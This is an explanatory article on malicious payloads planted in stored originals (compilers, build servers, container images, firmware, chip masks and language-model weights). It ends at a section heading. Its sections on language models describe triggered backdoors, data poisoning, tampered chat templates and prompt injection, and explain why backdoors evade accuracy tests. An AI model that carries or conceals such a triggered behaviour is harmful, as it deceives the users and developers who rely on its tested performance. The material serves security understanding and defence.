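# Malicious payloads in base models, templates and build artefacts

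## What is the difference between infecting a copy and infecting what copies are made from?

Makers of software, devices and AI models produce one stored original and then copy it many times. A software firm compiles a program once, and customers install it on thousands of machines. An AI company trains a language model once and runs many copies at once. An attacker who interferes with one running copy damages only that copy, unless they break into others as well. Changing the stored original affects every copy made from it afterwards, and often the products that other people build on it.

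An *artefact* is a stored object from which copies are made, such as a compiler, a disk image, a dataset or a file of model weights. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for securing software production, defines it as an "immutable blob of data". An *instance* is one running copy of an artefact, such as a server started from a disk image. A *derived artefact* is one built from an older artefact, and an artefact's *lineage* is the chain of artefacts it descends from.

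A *payload* is code or learned behaviour that an attacker has planted. Some payloads act all the time. Others, called *backdoors*, stay inactive until a particular input or condition, the *trigger*, activates them.

### From source code to a running server

Programmers write source code, the human-readable text of a program. A compiler, itself a program, translates that text into a binary, the file of machine instructions that a processor executes. A build server then packs the binary with libraries, settings and often a whole operating system into an image, a file from which a complete machine can start. A data centre starts its servers from the image, and each server is called an instance. When demand rises, the data centre starts more instances from the same file.

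Attackers have compromised most of these steps. SLSA lists a known case for each link of the chain. Intruders broke into the server that held the source code of PHP, a programming language, and made two malicious changes to the code. The attackers of the software company SolarWinds left the source alone and put an implant on the build platform, which added malicious behaviour during each build. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in 1984 that a compiler can also add malicious behaviour during a build. At Codecov, a company that makes testing tools, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage from which users downloaded the product.

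Attackers can also target the image. MITRE ATT&CK's *Implant Internal Image* (2019), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, describes an intruder in a victim's cloud environment who plants malicious code in the images stored there. The intruder keeps access if the tool that creates new machines always uses the latest image.

A binary usually contains libraries that other people wrote, and each library has its own source, compiler and publisher. SLSA therefore treats a supply chain as a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way arrows without loops, in which an artefact's history includes the histories of everything it depends on. The same threats apply at every dependency. In the event-stream case, the attacker controlled an innocuous-looking library and published a malicious binary version of it without a matching change to its source code.

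### From training data to a running assistant

A language model consists mainly of *weights*, which are matrices of numbers. Each layer multiplies its input by its weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function, and the last layer's output becomes a prediction of the next piece of text. *Training* sets the weights by repeatedly comparing the model's predictions with the right answers in a dataset and adjusting the weights to shrink the gap. People don't write the weights by hand and can't read them the way a programmer reads source code.

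Developers first train a model on a very large dataset, much of it collected from the public web. This produces a *base model*, which others adapt to their own uses. *Fine-tuning* adjusts an existing model's weights by training it further on a smaller dataset, such as a set of well-written replies to users' questions. *Distillation* trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, so the student need not receive any of the teacher's weights. A developer then packages the finished weights with the other files needed to run them, including the chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. A company loads this package onto its machines, and each loaded copy is a running assistant, called an instance.

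An attacker can enter this chain at the data, during training, or when somebody downloads a finished model. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that some datasets are lists of web addresses, and that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace what they serve. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested data poisoning on models of up to 13 billion parameters, or weights. A malicious contractor who runs the training has more freedom, and can alter the data, change the learning settings or edit the weights directly. Attackers can also offer a poisoned base model for download and wait for others to fine-tune it. Whoever repackages a model can tamper with the template or other files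 without changing the weights.

The two chains begin differently. SLSA defines a source as an artefact that people wrote or reviewed directly, and it traces provenance no further back. A large model has no such starting point. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model of 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training data, which no team of reviewers could read.

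*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes model lineage as a tree in which the root is a pretrained model and every other model has exactly one parent. Models with the same parent are siblings. A payload in the root can in principle reach every model in the tree, but a payload added to a later model can reach only that model's descendants, not its siblings.

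These trees can be large. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, and some lineages ran to nearly 40 generations. One base model from IBM had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, and the other 128 all descended from two of those eighteen. A payload in those two fine-tuned models could have reached the 128 without any change to IBM's file.

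The true families are probably larger, because Laufer and colleagues could count only the relationships that developers had logged. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), another study of the same repository, uses the usual definition of descent, which counts a model as derived if it adapts another model's weights, but not if it merely shares an architecture or code. This definition is sensible for fine-tuning, but it misses a student model that began with its own weights and learned from a teacher's outputs.

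### A backdoor as a conditional rule

The idea of hiding a payload in a neural network is older than today's language models. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces it to work by Geigel in 2013, in which a specific input sequence activated a payload in the weights. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, gave a formal definition that still serves. Let P be a function that looks at an input x and returns 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent. A backdoored model then follows a rule with two branches:

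- if P(x) = 1, the model follows policy A, which the attacker chose;
- if P(x) = 0, the model follows policy B, its ordinary behaviour.

A policy here is a way of turning inputs into outputs. In one *BadNets* experiment, the model classified photographs of US street signs. Policy B was to name the sign correctly. Policy A, triggered by a sticker on the sign, was to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

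An attacker who could choose the network's architecture could build a backdoor from two networks, one for the ordinary task and one to detect the trigger, with a final layer that picks between their answers. But the user normally specifies the architecture and would notice the extra parts. Gu and colleagues therefore added training examples that contained the trigger and carried the attacker's label, and the training algorithm found weights that handled both the ordinary task and the trigger inside the ordinary network. This leaves no separate component to find and delete. The backdoor also looks like normal function, because neural networks are meant to recognise properties of an input and respond to them.

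Triggers can take forms other than a sticker or a phrase. *You Are the Trigger* cites work in which fine-tuning the model sets off the payload, and other work that scatters the trigger in fragments across a conversation. Vassilev and colleagues point out that any trigger has to be rare in normal use, or users will run into the planted behaviour and become suspicious.

### Why a good test score says little

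Researchers describe a backdoored model with two numbers, which *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) expresses as ratios. The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered trials in which the planted behaviour occurs. *Clean accuracy* is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model answers correctly. The two ratios have no trials in common, so either can be near 100% whatever the value of the other.

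Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a model that answers questions about capital cities, and users sometimes suggest a wrong answer in the question. Ordinary training examples teach the model to give the right capital anyway, while poisoned examples, which begin with a short trigger phrase, teach it to agree with the user. After training, the model follows the wrong suggestion in nearly every triggered trial, and its clean accuracy stays at about 88%. The task is artificial and the models are small, but the pattern also appears in larger ones. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports on language models that call outside tools, the largest with about 20 billion parameters. In every configuration, the attack succeeded on more than 94% of 1,000 triggered queries, and scores on MT-Bench, a standard test of conversational ability, fell by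 less than 1%.

An ordinary accuracy test can easily miss a payload that needs a trigger. Suppose a model has a clean accuracy of 88%, the trigger occurs in one test question out of a thousand, and the payload always produces a wrong answer. The measured accuracy falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while chance alone moves the score on a 10,000-question test by about a third of a point. A well-chosen trigger would not occur in the test at all. Guessing the trigger is also impractical, because Khilar's main model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and the trigger in the worked example is four tokens long, so there are almost six billion billion possible sequences.

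Testers sometimes set off a payload by accident. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* ran 5,000 general queries through each configuration to measure how often this happens. One-word triggers misfired on about 1% of queries, often enough for a careful tester to notice something odd. For triggers of two or more words, the rate was 0.3% or lower.

A payload without a trigger is much easier to catch. Gu and colleagues contrast their attack with an earlier one by Shen and others, which poisoned 10% of the training data and made a model misclassify one category 99% of the time. Anyone who tested that model on held-out data would have seen the failure. A *BadNets* attacker plans for that test, so the backdoored model must reach whatever accuracy the user demands. The user can't measure the attack success rate without knowing the trigger, because the measurement requires triggered inputs. The published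 rates come from researchers who planted the backdoors themselves.

### Break-ins, prompt injections and accidental flaws

A break-in to a running machine can do as much harm as a payload in an image, but it affects only that instance. The owner can shut the machine down and start a fresh one from a clean image. When the payload is in the image itself, the fresh machine has it too, and repairing running copies one by one leaves the source in place. A break-in to a running machine can also lead to an attack on the image. MITRE ATT&CK describes a case where an intruder uses access to a running environment to reach the stored images.

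Prompt injection attacks a language model through the text it reads while running. Vassilev and colleagues explain that a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or document and the model may follow them. The weights do not change, and a new session starts without the injected text. The attack can recur if another session reads the same page, but removing the page removes the malicious text. By contrast, an instruction that an attacker writes into the chat template ships with the artefact and reaches every conversation.

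Accidental flaws are the hardest to separate from payloads, because they spread by the same route. A bug in a shared library reaches every program that includes the library, and a weakness in a base model can reach the applications that developers build on it. The difference is that nobody introduced these flaws on purpose. Gu and colleagues make this distinction when they describe adversarial examples, small changes to an input that make a model fail, as "bugs in non-malicious models". An attacker who uses adversarial examples finds an existing weakness, whereas one who plants a backdoor creates the weakness.

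OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how an accidental habit spread from one model generation to the next. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The company traced the habit to a reward, a score used in training to reinforce some outputs over others. The reward was meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality, but in 76.2% of the audited datasets it scored answers with creature words higher than answers without them. The habit also grew at nearly the same relative rate in outputs without the Nerdy setting, and outputs from earlier models carried it into the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool to limit mentions of goblins.

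This is the company's own reconstruction, not a controlled experiment, but a planted behaviour could also follow the path it describes, from a training signal to a model's outputs to the next model's data. Users caught the goblins because they kept turning up in ordinary conversation, whereas an attacker would choose a trigger that keeps the planted behaviour from appearing there.

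## How can a compiler or build server plant a payload that the source code does not show?

Programmers review source code, but computers run the binaries built from it. An attacker who controls the build can put a payload into the binary without changing the source. Paul Karger and Roger Schell described this possibility in 1974, in a security evaluation of Multics that the US Air Force published. Multics was a multi-user operating system, and it was then the most secure system on the market.

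In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) recall testing, as part of the Multics evaluation, whether a manufacturer would notice a hidden payload before shipping it. They planted a trap door (an older word for a backdoor) in the Multics development system at MIT, and Honeywell, the manufacturer, shipped it to a computer in the basement of the Pentagon. The trap door was harmless, but changing one instruction would have made it usable. They hinted at it in their report, but nobody found it until about a year after publication, when it returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors.

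The 1974 report described trap doors made by patching binaries. As a remedy, it suggested that customers recompile the system from source, which the Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to deliver for that purpose. The report also explained how this remedy could fail. If the attacker has changed the source too, recompiling installs the payload. And if the compiler contains a trap door, it can add payloads to the operating system during compilation. It can also detect when it is compiling a new version of itself and copy the trap door into that version.

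Karger and Schell only described the compiler attack. Ken Thompson built it for an early version of Unix and explained how it worked in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), the printed version of his Turing Award lecture. He credited the idea to an Air Force document that he could no longer identify, and Karger and Schell later gave him a new copy.

### Thompson's three stages

The first stage is to write a program that prints its own source code. The program stores its text once, as data, with a gap where the data itself belongs. It prints the stored text and fills the gap with another copy of the same text. Without the gap, the stored text would have to contain itself and would never end. Thompson needed two properties of such programs: another program can easily write them, and they can carry any amount of extra material, which they reproduce along with themselves.

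The second stage works because the C compiler is itself written in C, so the existing compiler binary compiles the source code of the next one. Thompson's example is the vertical tab character, written `\v` in C. The compiler's source contains a rule that says, in effect, "when you read `\v`, produce `\v`". This rule is circular, and an older compiler that does not support `\v` will reject it. The programmer therefore first writes the character's number, 11, into the rule, compiles the compiler and installs the result. The programmer can then restore the circular rule, because the installed binary already contains the number. After that, the number 11 no longer appears in the source, but every new compiler binary gets it from the binary that compiled it.

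In the third stage Thompson used the same method to hide a payload. He made two additions to the compiler's source:

- When the compiler reads the source of the login program, which checks users' passwords, it produces a version that accepts a second password as well as the right one.
- When the compiler reads its own source, it inserts both additions.

With only the first addition, anyone who glanced through the compiler's source would see the change. The second addition makes the compiler insert both additions itself, so they can be deleted from the source. To do this, the compiler needs a copy of their text, including the part that does the inserting, and the trick from the first stage supplies it. Thompson compiled the altered source once, installed the binary and restored the clean source.

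### Why clean source produces an infected compiler

Thompson said at a conference in March 2023 that nobody had ever asked him for the code. Russ Cox's *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) describes how he asked for it and ran it on an emulated 1970s Unix system. The table shows what Cox compiled and what the compiler produced.

| Source code | Compiler binary used | Result | Size of result |
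|---|---|---|---|
| Clean compiler source | Clean | Clean compiler | 10,724 bytes |
| Altered compiler source | Clean | Infected compiler | 12,918 bytes |
| Clean compiler source | Infected | Infected compiler | 12,918 bytes |
| Clean login source | Infected | Login program with a backdoor | Not reported |

The builds in the first and third rows use the same source code but produce different binaries. Only the build in the second row needs malicious source code, and the attacker can delete that code right after the build. Cox then installed the infected compiler, rebuilt both the compiler and the login program from clean source, and logged in as administrator with the hidden password.

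A little notation shows why repeated rebuilding doesn't help. Write B(s) for the binary that a compiler B produces from source s. With s as the clean compiler source, a clean compiler C and an infected compiler I satisfy

C(s) = C and I(s) = I.

The clean and infected compilers each reproduce themselves from the same source, so a developer can recompile repeatedly, get the same result every time and still not know whether the compiler is infected. Cox checked this for the infected compiler. His first infected binary differed by six bytes from the compiler it produced, because the compiler wrote the source file's name into the binary and he had used two different names. After one more round of compilation, the files were identical.

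The whole attack took 99 lines of code and a 20-line script, which surprised Cox. He had expected it to work on the compiler's internal representation of a program, but it only edits text. As the compiler reads a program line by line, the added code looks for one distinctive line from the login program and a few from the compiler, and inserts text after them. It switches itself off when a programmer asks to see this intermediate text, where the additions would be visible. Cox wrote a version for the modern Go compiler that changes the message printed by a simple test program. After he deleted the source changes and rebuilt the compiler from clean source, the test program still printed the wrong message.

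The method is fragile because it depends on the exact wording of the code it targets. Someone who rewrote one of the matched lines in the compiler for an unrelated reason could have ended the infection or caused a build error that revealed it.

Thompson also tricked another Unix group, PWB, into copying the compiler, and the group's login program acquired the backdoor. The published accounts differ in detail, but Cox concludes that the group became suspicious because the compiler grew every time it compiled itself. A bug in Thompson's code was adding an extra zero byte to a stored string. PWB eventually stopped the backdoor from copying itself into new compilers and got a clean compiler, though according to Thompson they never worked out what had been wrong. All the accounts agree that the compiler spread no further. Like the Multics trap door, the backdoor came to light because of a mistake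 in the payload rather than because anyone read the source.

### Induc: a virus in a library file

Cox observes that attackers have far easier routes than Thompson's. In the next three cases, the attackers left the compiler itself alone and changed something it used.

Induc, a virus that researchers identified in August 2009, attacked Delphi, a set of programming tools. Delphi compiles each source file into an intermediate file, then links the intermediate files into a program. According to Kaspersky (2009), when somebody starts an infected program, Induc looks for a suitable version of Delphi on the computer. If it finds one, it adds its own code to the source of one standard library file, compiles it and deletes the altered source, leaving the infected intermediate file in place. Nearly all Delphi projects use that library file, so nearly every program the developer builds from then on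 contains the virus, even though the developer's own source code is clean.

Thompson's payload passes directly from one compiler to the next. Induc spreads from a developer's tools into the programs they build, and then into the tools of another developer who runs one of those programs. A developer who reinstalled Delphi and then ran one of their own infected programs would also infect the new installation.

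Induc spread widely but did nothing else. eWeek's *Security Researchers Find Virus Targeting Delphi Programs* reports that the security company Sophos had received more than 3,000 different infected programs by 19 August. According to *A short history of Induc*, on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, the infected programs included a popular media player, a popular messaging program and software on magazine cover discs. Some were themselves malicious, including bank-fraud programs that several criminal groups in Brazil had evidently compiled with infected copies of Delphi.

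Securelist estimates that Induc went undetected for a year or more, but the earliest infected files it had seen dated from November or December 2008, so the firm evidence covers about nine months. Antivirus products missed it because it stole nothing and opened no network connections, so they had no suspicious behaviour to detect. Several security companies had put infected programs on their lists of known safe software because the programs came from legitimate developers.

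When an antivirus product removed the virus from the messaging program, QIP, the program's file failed its own check for changes. Each time QIP started, it checked its file against a stored checksum, a number calculated from the file's contents. The developers' tools had calculated that number with the virus already inside, so the cleaned file no longer matched it. Internet News' *Delphi malware is an unusual threat* quotes Sophos's advice that infected programs needed a clean recompilation.

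### XcodeGhost: a tampered copy of the tools

Xcode is Apple's official program for building iPhone apps. In 2015 the installer was nearly three gigabytes, and downloads from Apple's servers could be very slow in China, so some developers got their copies elsewhere. Somebody exploited this by posting links to altered installers on forums that Chinese developers used. Palo Alto Networks' *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps* found that the posted copies of every version from 6.1 to 6.4 were infected.

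The attacker had added a file of compiled code with the same name as one of Apple's standard system components, in a folder that Xcode searches by default when it links an app. Xcode therefore built the malicious code into apps without any change to the developers' source. The file could not run by itself, and its unusual format crashed some analysis tools. Inside an app, the code collected information such as the device's name, language and network type, and sent it to the attacker's servers.

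At least two well-known apps had passed Apple's review when Palo Alto Networks published its analysis. According to internal Apple emails released in a later court case and reported in Vice's *The Fortnite Trial Is Exposing Details About the Biggest iPhone Hack*, more than 2,500 apps were affected and 128 million customers had downloaded them, 18 million of them in the United States. These figures measure only exposure to the malware. Apple said it had no information that anyone had used the malware maliciously, and Palo Alto Networks thought the code had passed review because its behaviour was fairly mild.

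An app infected with XcodeGhost could reach millions of phones, but it did not infect other developers' copies of Xcode, so the attacker needed developers to keep downloading the altered installer. XcodeGhost was easier to detect than Thompson's compiler, because a developer who checked the installer's digital signature would have seen that it contained extra files. However, Palo Alto Networks warned that malware already on a developer's Mac could put the same kind of file into a genuine copy of Xcode without special permission.

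### SUNSPOT: a source file swapped during the build

The SolarWinds attackers chose a single build process and studied it for months. Many large companies and US government agencies used Orion, SolarWinds' network management software. According to Krebs on Security (2021), the intruders first entered the company's development environment in September 2019. In October SolarWinds unknowingly shipped a version of Orion containing harmless test code. SolarWinds believes the intruders were using it to check that they could insert code into its builds. Karger and Schell had taken a similar precaution in the 1970s, when they debugged their attack on a duplicate machine before using it at MIT.

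The real attack followed in February 2020. It used two programs, SUNSPOT, which ran on the build server, and SUNBURST, the backdoor that SUNSPOT inserted into Orion. The security company CrowdStrike helped with the investigation, and CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* reconstructs the sequence:

1. SUNSPOT checked the server's running programs every second for Microsoft's build tool.
2. When it found the tool running, it read the tool's instructions from memory to see whether the job was a build of Orion.
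3. If so, it calculated a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, for the source file it meant to replace. It went ahead only if the hash matched the version the attackers expected, and it checked its own replacement file in the same way.
4. It saved a copy of the original and put the altered file in its place before the compiler read it.
5. The compiler built Orion as usual, with SUNBURST now part of the source.
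6. When the build tool finished, SUNSPOT restored the original file and deleted the backup.

The attackers' main worry was a failed build, which developers would have investigated. The hash check was probably there to stop SUNSPOT from replacing a newer version of the file with incompatible code. The attackers also suppressed compiler warnings about their lines, which kept those lines out of the build logs. They included a way to stop SUNSPOT safely, since simply shutting it down in the middle of a build could have left a half-altered source file behind.

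SolarWinds then signed the finished software and sent it to customers as a normal update. The genuine signature showed that SolarWinds had signed the file, but not that the file matched the reviewed source. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* states that the attackers never modified the company's source code repository.

About 18,000 customers downloaded an infected version, but SolarWinds estimated that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them through SUNBURST (The Record, *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*). Many of the others never installed the update or ran it on networks with no outside connection, and the attackers targeted only some of the rest. The attackers removed their code from the build environment in June 2020, six months before the attack became public. In April 2021, the US and UK governments attributed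 the intrusion to Russia (Ashdown, 2021).

SUNSPOT was ordinary malware on a server, and it restarted whenever the server did. Nothing in Orion could carry it to another build machine, so building the same source on a clean server would have produced a clean product. Thompson's attack would survive a move to a new server if the developers copied the old compiler onto it.

### What reading source code can establish

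Reading the source can show what a program will do only if the compiler read that same text and the compiler, libraries and other build tools added nothing of their own. Review can still catch a malicious change to the repository itself, as happened with PHP. A thorough reviewer will also read the build scripts and test files, where the attacker hid parts of the XZ Utils backdoor.

Source review can't establish that a build used the reviewed code or that nothing else went into the program. Somebody could have read every line in SolarWinds' repository and found nothing wrong, because the altered file existed only on the build server during a build. With Induc and XcodeGhost, the build used the developers' source but also included a payload from a compiled file that most developers would never think to open. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" can make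 untrusted code safe to use.

Investigators can still find such payloads in the binary, because they have to be there in order to run. CrowdStrike turned an infected copy of Orion back into readable code, and the result closely resembled the source that the attackers had inserted. Palo Alto Networks found XcodeGhost's code in a music app downloaded from the App Store. But in both cases the investigators already had a reason to look. Apple's reviewers had access to the finished apps and still approved them.

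Comparison is more promising than reading if there is something trustworthy to compare with. Thompson's infected compiler was 2,194 bytes larger than the clean one, an obvious difference to anyone who has both. A developer with only the suspect binary can create a second one by compiling the same source with an independent compiler, which is the basis of diverse double-compiling. Cox notes that hardly anyone makes such checks, even for open-source systems such as Linux.

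Thompson pointed out that the compiler was only one possible target. He could have used any program that handles other programs, such as the loader that brings a program into memory, or even the microcode inside a processor. He expected payloads at these lower levels to be harder to detect, and a well-installed one in microcode to be almost impossible to find.

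## How do container images, firmware and chip designs pass a payload to every copy?

Finished binaries usually ship with other software. Developers pack them into container images, and device makers build them into firmware, so a payload in one small component can reach people who have never heard of that component. The processors that run this software are also copies, made in a factory from a single design.

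### How one image includes another

A container is a program that runs with its own files, separate from the rest of the machine. Those files come from a container image. Docker is a widely used tool for making these images, and Docker Hub is a public site where people publish them in collections called repositories.

A container image is a stack of layers. The lowest layer usually holds a small Linux system, and each layer above it records the files that one step of the build added, changed or deleted. Most developers start from somebody else's image, called the base image, and Docker adds their layers on top without changing the ones below. A hash identifies each layer, so a layer has the same hash in every image that includes it.

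When a later layer replaces a file from a lower one, the running container uses the new file, but the old one still ships in the image. A derived image also keeps the old layers of its base until its own developer rebuilds it, even if the publisher of the base image has fixed a problem.

### XZ Utils: from a tampered release to Docker Hub

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools for Linux. *Persistent Risk* (2025), by Binarly, a company that analyses binaries and firmware, recounts how a developer using the name Jia Tan spent two years building credibility in the project and then inserted a backdoor. The release archive, from which Linux distributions build their packages, contained a build script that was missing from the public source repository. During the build, this script extracted the payload from files that looked like test data and added it to XZ's compression library.

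The payload targeted OpenSSH, the server program administrators use to log in to a machine remotely. On affected systems, OpenSSH loads the XZ library, and the payload redirected some of the functions that handle login keys. According to Anvilogic's *Backdoored XZ-Utils Library Persists in Public Docker Hub Repositories*, an attacker with the matching private key could skip the login and run commands with full administrator rights. Connecting to an infected server without that key did not trigger the backdoor.

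Debian, Fedora and openSUSE distributed packages with the payload. The backdoor became public at the end of March 2024, soon after the first tampered release, so it had reached mostly test versions of Linux. *CPython, PyPI, and many Python packages are not affected by the backdoor* found that the official Docker images for Python were unaffected because they used other releases.

Debian also has official Docker images, including images of its test versions. The test images dated 11 March 2024 contained the infected library because the people who made them had installed Debian's current packages, as they always did.

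Sixteen months after the disclosure, Binarly found that 12 of these Debian images were still on Docker Hub. The company had collected nearly 15 terabytes of images for another project and used them to test its detection of malicious code. Binarly's list of hashes shows that some infected layers were copied into more than one image. The 12 images contain only eight different infected layers, and the images tagged "experimental" and "unstable", for example, share one.

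Binarly then looked for images that other people had built on these 12. Docker offers no way to look up a base image and list its descendants, so the researchers used a script that fetched every image in a repository and checked whether it descended from an infected one. Docker Hub has nearly 12 million repositories, too many to check this way, so they drew up a list by hand, partly by searching Google for the hashes of the infected layers.

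This search found 24 more entries in ten repositories, bringing the total to more than 35 images. Some appeared to be personal projects. Two of the repositories supply images for machines that build and test other people's software, and an intruder on those machines could go on to attack the software they build.

The true number could be much higher. Binarly checked only a small part of Docker Hub and stopped at images built directly on the infected Debian ones, although those could be the base for further images. It also left out Fedora, openSUSE and other distributions because only Debian kept its old images on the site. However, a container descended from an infected image isn't necessarily vulnerable, since a later layer may have replaced the library with a clean version.

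### Should Debian have deleted the images?

Binarly asked Debian's cloud team to remove the images and listed the ten that had tags (Takahiro, 2025, *Bug#1110476*). The team replied that it did not maintain these images and that Binarly should contact the people who did (noah, 2025).

Those maintainers declined. According to It's FOSS, a Linux news site, they considered the images too old and not really dangerous. TechRadar's *Docker could still be hosting a whole load of potentially malicious images* reports that they kept the images as "historical artifacts" and thought nobody should be using such outdated versions.

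Binarly agreed that users should choose current images and that the practical risk was limited, because an attack requires the private key, a running SSH server and network access to that server. But it still considered it a significant risk to leave a public image containing a backdoor that attackers might reach over a network.

Debian's advice to pick the newest version works for people who use Debian's own images, but less well for users of derived images. In four of Binarly's 24 entries, the infected image was the latest one available, so users who followed the advice would have got the backdoor. Deleting the Debian images would not have helped them, because a derived image keeps the layers it was built with. It would only have stopped developers from building new images on the infected ones.

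The immediate danger was probably small, and Binarly reports no attack through these images. A payload that needed no private key would be much more serious, and investigators would still have to search for it without an index.

### Keenadu: a backdoor in tablet firmware

Firmware is the software a manufacturer installs on a device before selling it. On an Android phone or tablet it includes the whole operating system, and every unit of a model normally gets the same firmware image. In February 2026, Kaspersky described a backdoor called Keenadu in the firmware of tablets from several brands. *Divide and conquer*, the company's technical account on Securelist, traces the backdoor to one malicious library.

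Keenadu's library was a file of compiled code in the firmware's source repository. It sat in a folder for components from the chip maker MediaTek and was named like one, but MediaTek has no such component. When the manufacturer built the firmware, the build tools copied this code into a standard Android library, where somebody had added a single call to start it. The file could stay in the repository because it looked like an ordinary supplier's file, whereas SUNSPOT replaced a source file at SolarWinds only while a build was running.

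Android creates every app from a process called Zygote. The altered library is part of this process, so each app starts with a copy of the backdoor. Android normally isolates apps from one another, but this gives little protection when the malicious code is already in all of them. Another part of Keenadu runs in the most privileged system process and can give any app any permission.

Keenadu's operators use this access to download further modules. The ones Kaspersky obtained mostly made money from advertising, for example by generating fake clicks or claiming payment for apps users had installed themselves. The operators' server supplied nothing until two and a half months after the backdoor first became active on a device. Kaspersky got the modules sooner by sending the server a request with a false activation date.

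The researchers studied firmware files published by Alldocube, one of the affected manufacturers. All the images they analysed had valid digital signatures. An attacker who had broken into only the update server would not normally have had the signing keys, so Kaspersky thinks it highly probable that someone added the payload during the build, before signing.

The published files also show that the infection persisted across versions. The iPlay 50 mini Pro firmware of 18 August 2023 was infected, as was every later version that Kaspersky examined, including some released after Alldocube had publicly acknowledged malware in one of its tablets. A related model, the NFE, started with clean firmware in November 2023, but every later version up to May 2024 contained Keenadu. An official update could therefore have infected an NFE tablet that was clean when bought.

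### Why a factory reset brings Keenadu back

A factory reset erases the owner's apps and data but doesn't replace the operating system. Android keeps the system in a separate partition, a reserved section of storage that modern versions treat as read-only. Keenadu's library is in that partition, and when the device runs, it unpacks the next part of the backdoor into the data area. A reset wipes the unpacked part, but the library can write it again when the device restarts.

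The owner can't delete the library, because Android can't start without it. They need clean firmware from the manufacturer. If there is none, they can try to install a clean version by hand, but this can leave the device unusable. Alldocube announced updates for four models on 4 March 2026, according to the Czech news report *Čínský malware je předinstalovaný v mnoha Android tabletech už z výroby* from Centrum.cz. Kaspersky checked the new versions Alldocube sent it and found them clean.

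Google says in Android Authority's *Multiple brands of Android tablets shipped with built-in malware* (2026) that its Play Protect service automatically protects users from known versions of Keenadu. The service can warn users and disable malicious apps. This helps against the Keenadu modules that Kaspersky found in ordinary apps, but disabling an app doesn't repair a system library.

### How common is infected firmware?

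In its February account, Kaspersky counted 13,715 users who had encountered Keenadu or its modules. *Preinstalled Keenadu malware turns up on 220,000+ Android devices* (Markovic, 2026) reports Kaspersky's much higher count for the first ten months of the year. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, and better detection could explain some of the increase. Both also depend on what Kaspersky's products can detect.

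By early March, Sophos had used its own products to find more than 500 infected devices in 40 countries, across nearly 50 models, none of them from Alldocube. The payload in these devices was in the launcher, the system app that displays the home screen, so the attackers evidently had more than one way into firmware.

Keenadu is one of several such families. Another, Triada, is about ten years old. Markovic reports that 88% of the devices on which Kaspersky found preinstalled malware in 2026 had Keenadu or Triada. ThaiCERT's *Warning* (2025) describes a version of Triada in counterfeit phones, with more than 2,600 infections in Russia in two weeks of March 2025. BADBOX is probably larger than either. Centrum.cz cites a Google figure of more than ten million devices for BADBOX 2.0, the second version, none of them certified by Google. Kaspersky found BADBOX installing a Keenadu module on some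 devices, but believes different groups run the two.

New cases have kept appearing. *Pre-Baked Firmware Malware Hits Budget Android Devices in 150+ Countries* (Townsend, 2026) covers a campaign on cheap smartphones that the security company Bitdefender discovered and named Midnight Mimosa.

It is often unclear who added the payload. Kaspersky thinks the tablet brands probably didn't know about the Keenadu malware, since the malware imitated legitimate components. A dishonest contractor can supply infected firmware to an honest brand, and some manufacturers install malware themselves. Google blames the manufacturer for a backdoor in TV boxes, according to TechSpot's *Cheap Android TV boxes came with malware* (2026).

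### A payload in a chip design

Engineers describe a new chip in a language that resembles program code. Software turns this description into logic gates, the small circuits that perform basic operations, and then into a layout, a drawing of every transistor and wire. A factory makes masks from the layout and uses them like stencils to print the same pattern on one silicon wafer after another. An extra circuit in the layout or the masks therefore appears in every chip, and no software update can remove it.

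Most chip companies send their finished layouts to an outside manufacturer because building a factory is expensive. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) cites a forecast that a production line for the smallest transistors would cost $20 billion by 2020. The paper examines what a dishonest manufacturer could do. It assumes the attacker can't enlarge the chip or move its parts, but can add a small circuit in the gaps that every layout contains.

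The added circuit, a hardware Trojan called A2, counts how often a chosen wire switches on and off. It uses a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge, because an ordinary digital counter would need many gates. The circuit adds a little charge to the capacitor every time the wire switches. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the circuit changes the bit in the processor that records whether the current program has administrator rights.

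To add the charge, the circuit fills a small capacitor and then connects it to the main one. With capacitances C₁ (small) and C₂ (main), a supply voltage V and a voltage V₀ already on the main capacitor, each switch raises the main capacitor's voltage by

ΔV = C₁ × (V − V₀) / (C₁ + C₂).

The steps get smaller as the main capacitor fills, and charge leaks out constantly. If the wire switches slowly, the leakage cancels the steps before the voltage reaches the threshold. The attacker therefore looks for a wire that rarely switches in normal use but that a specially written program can switch very quickly. About 3% of the wires in the test processor were almost inactive while it ran an ordinary program. Once the attack program stops, the charge drains within microseconds and the trigger resets.

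### How the researchers tested A2

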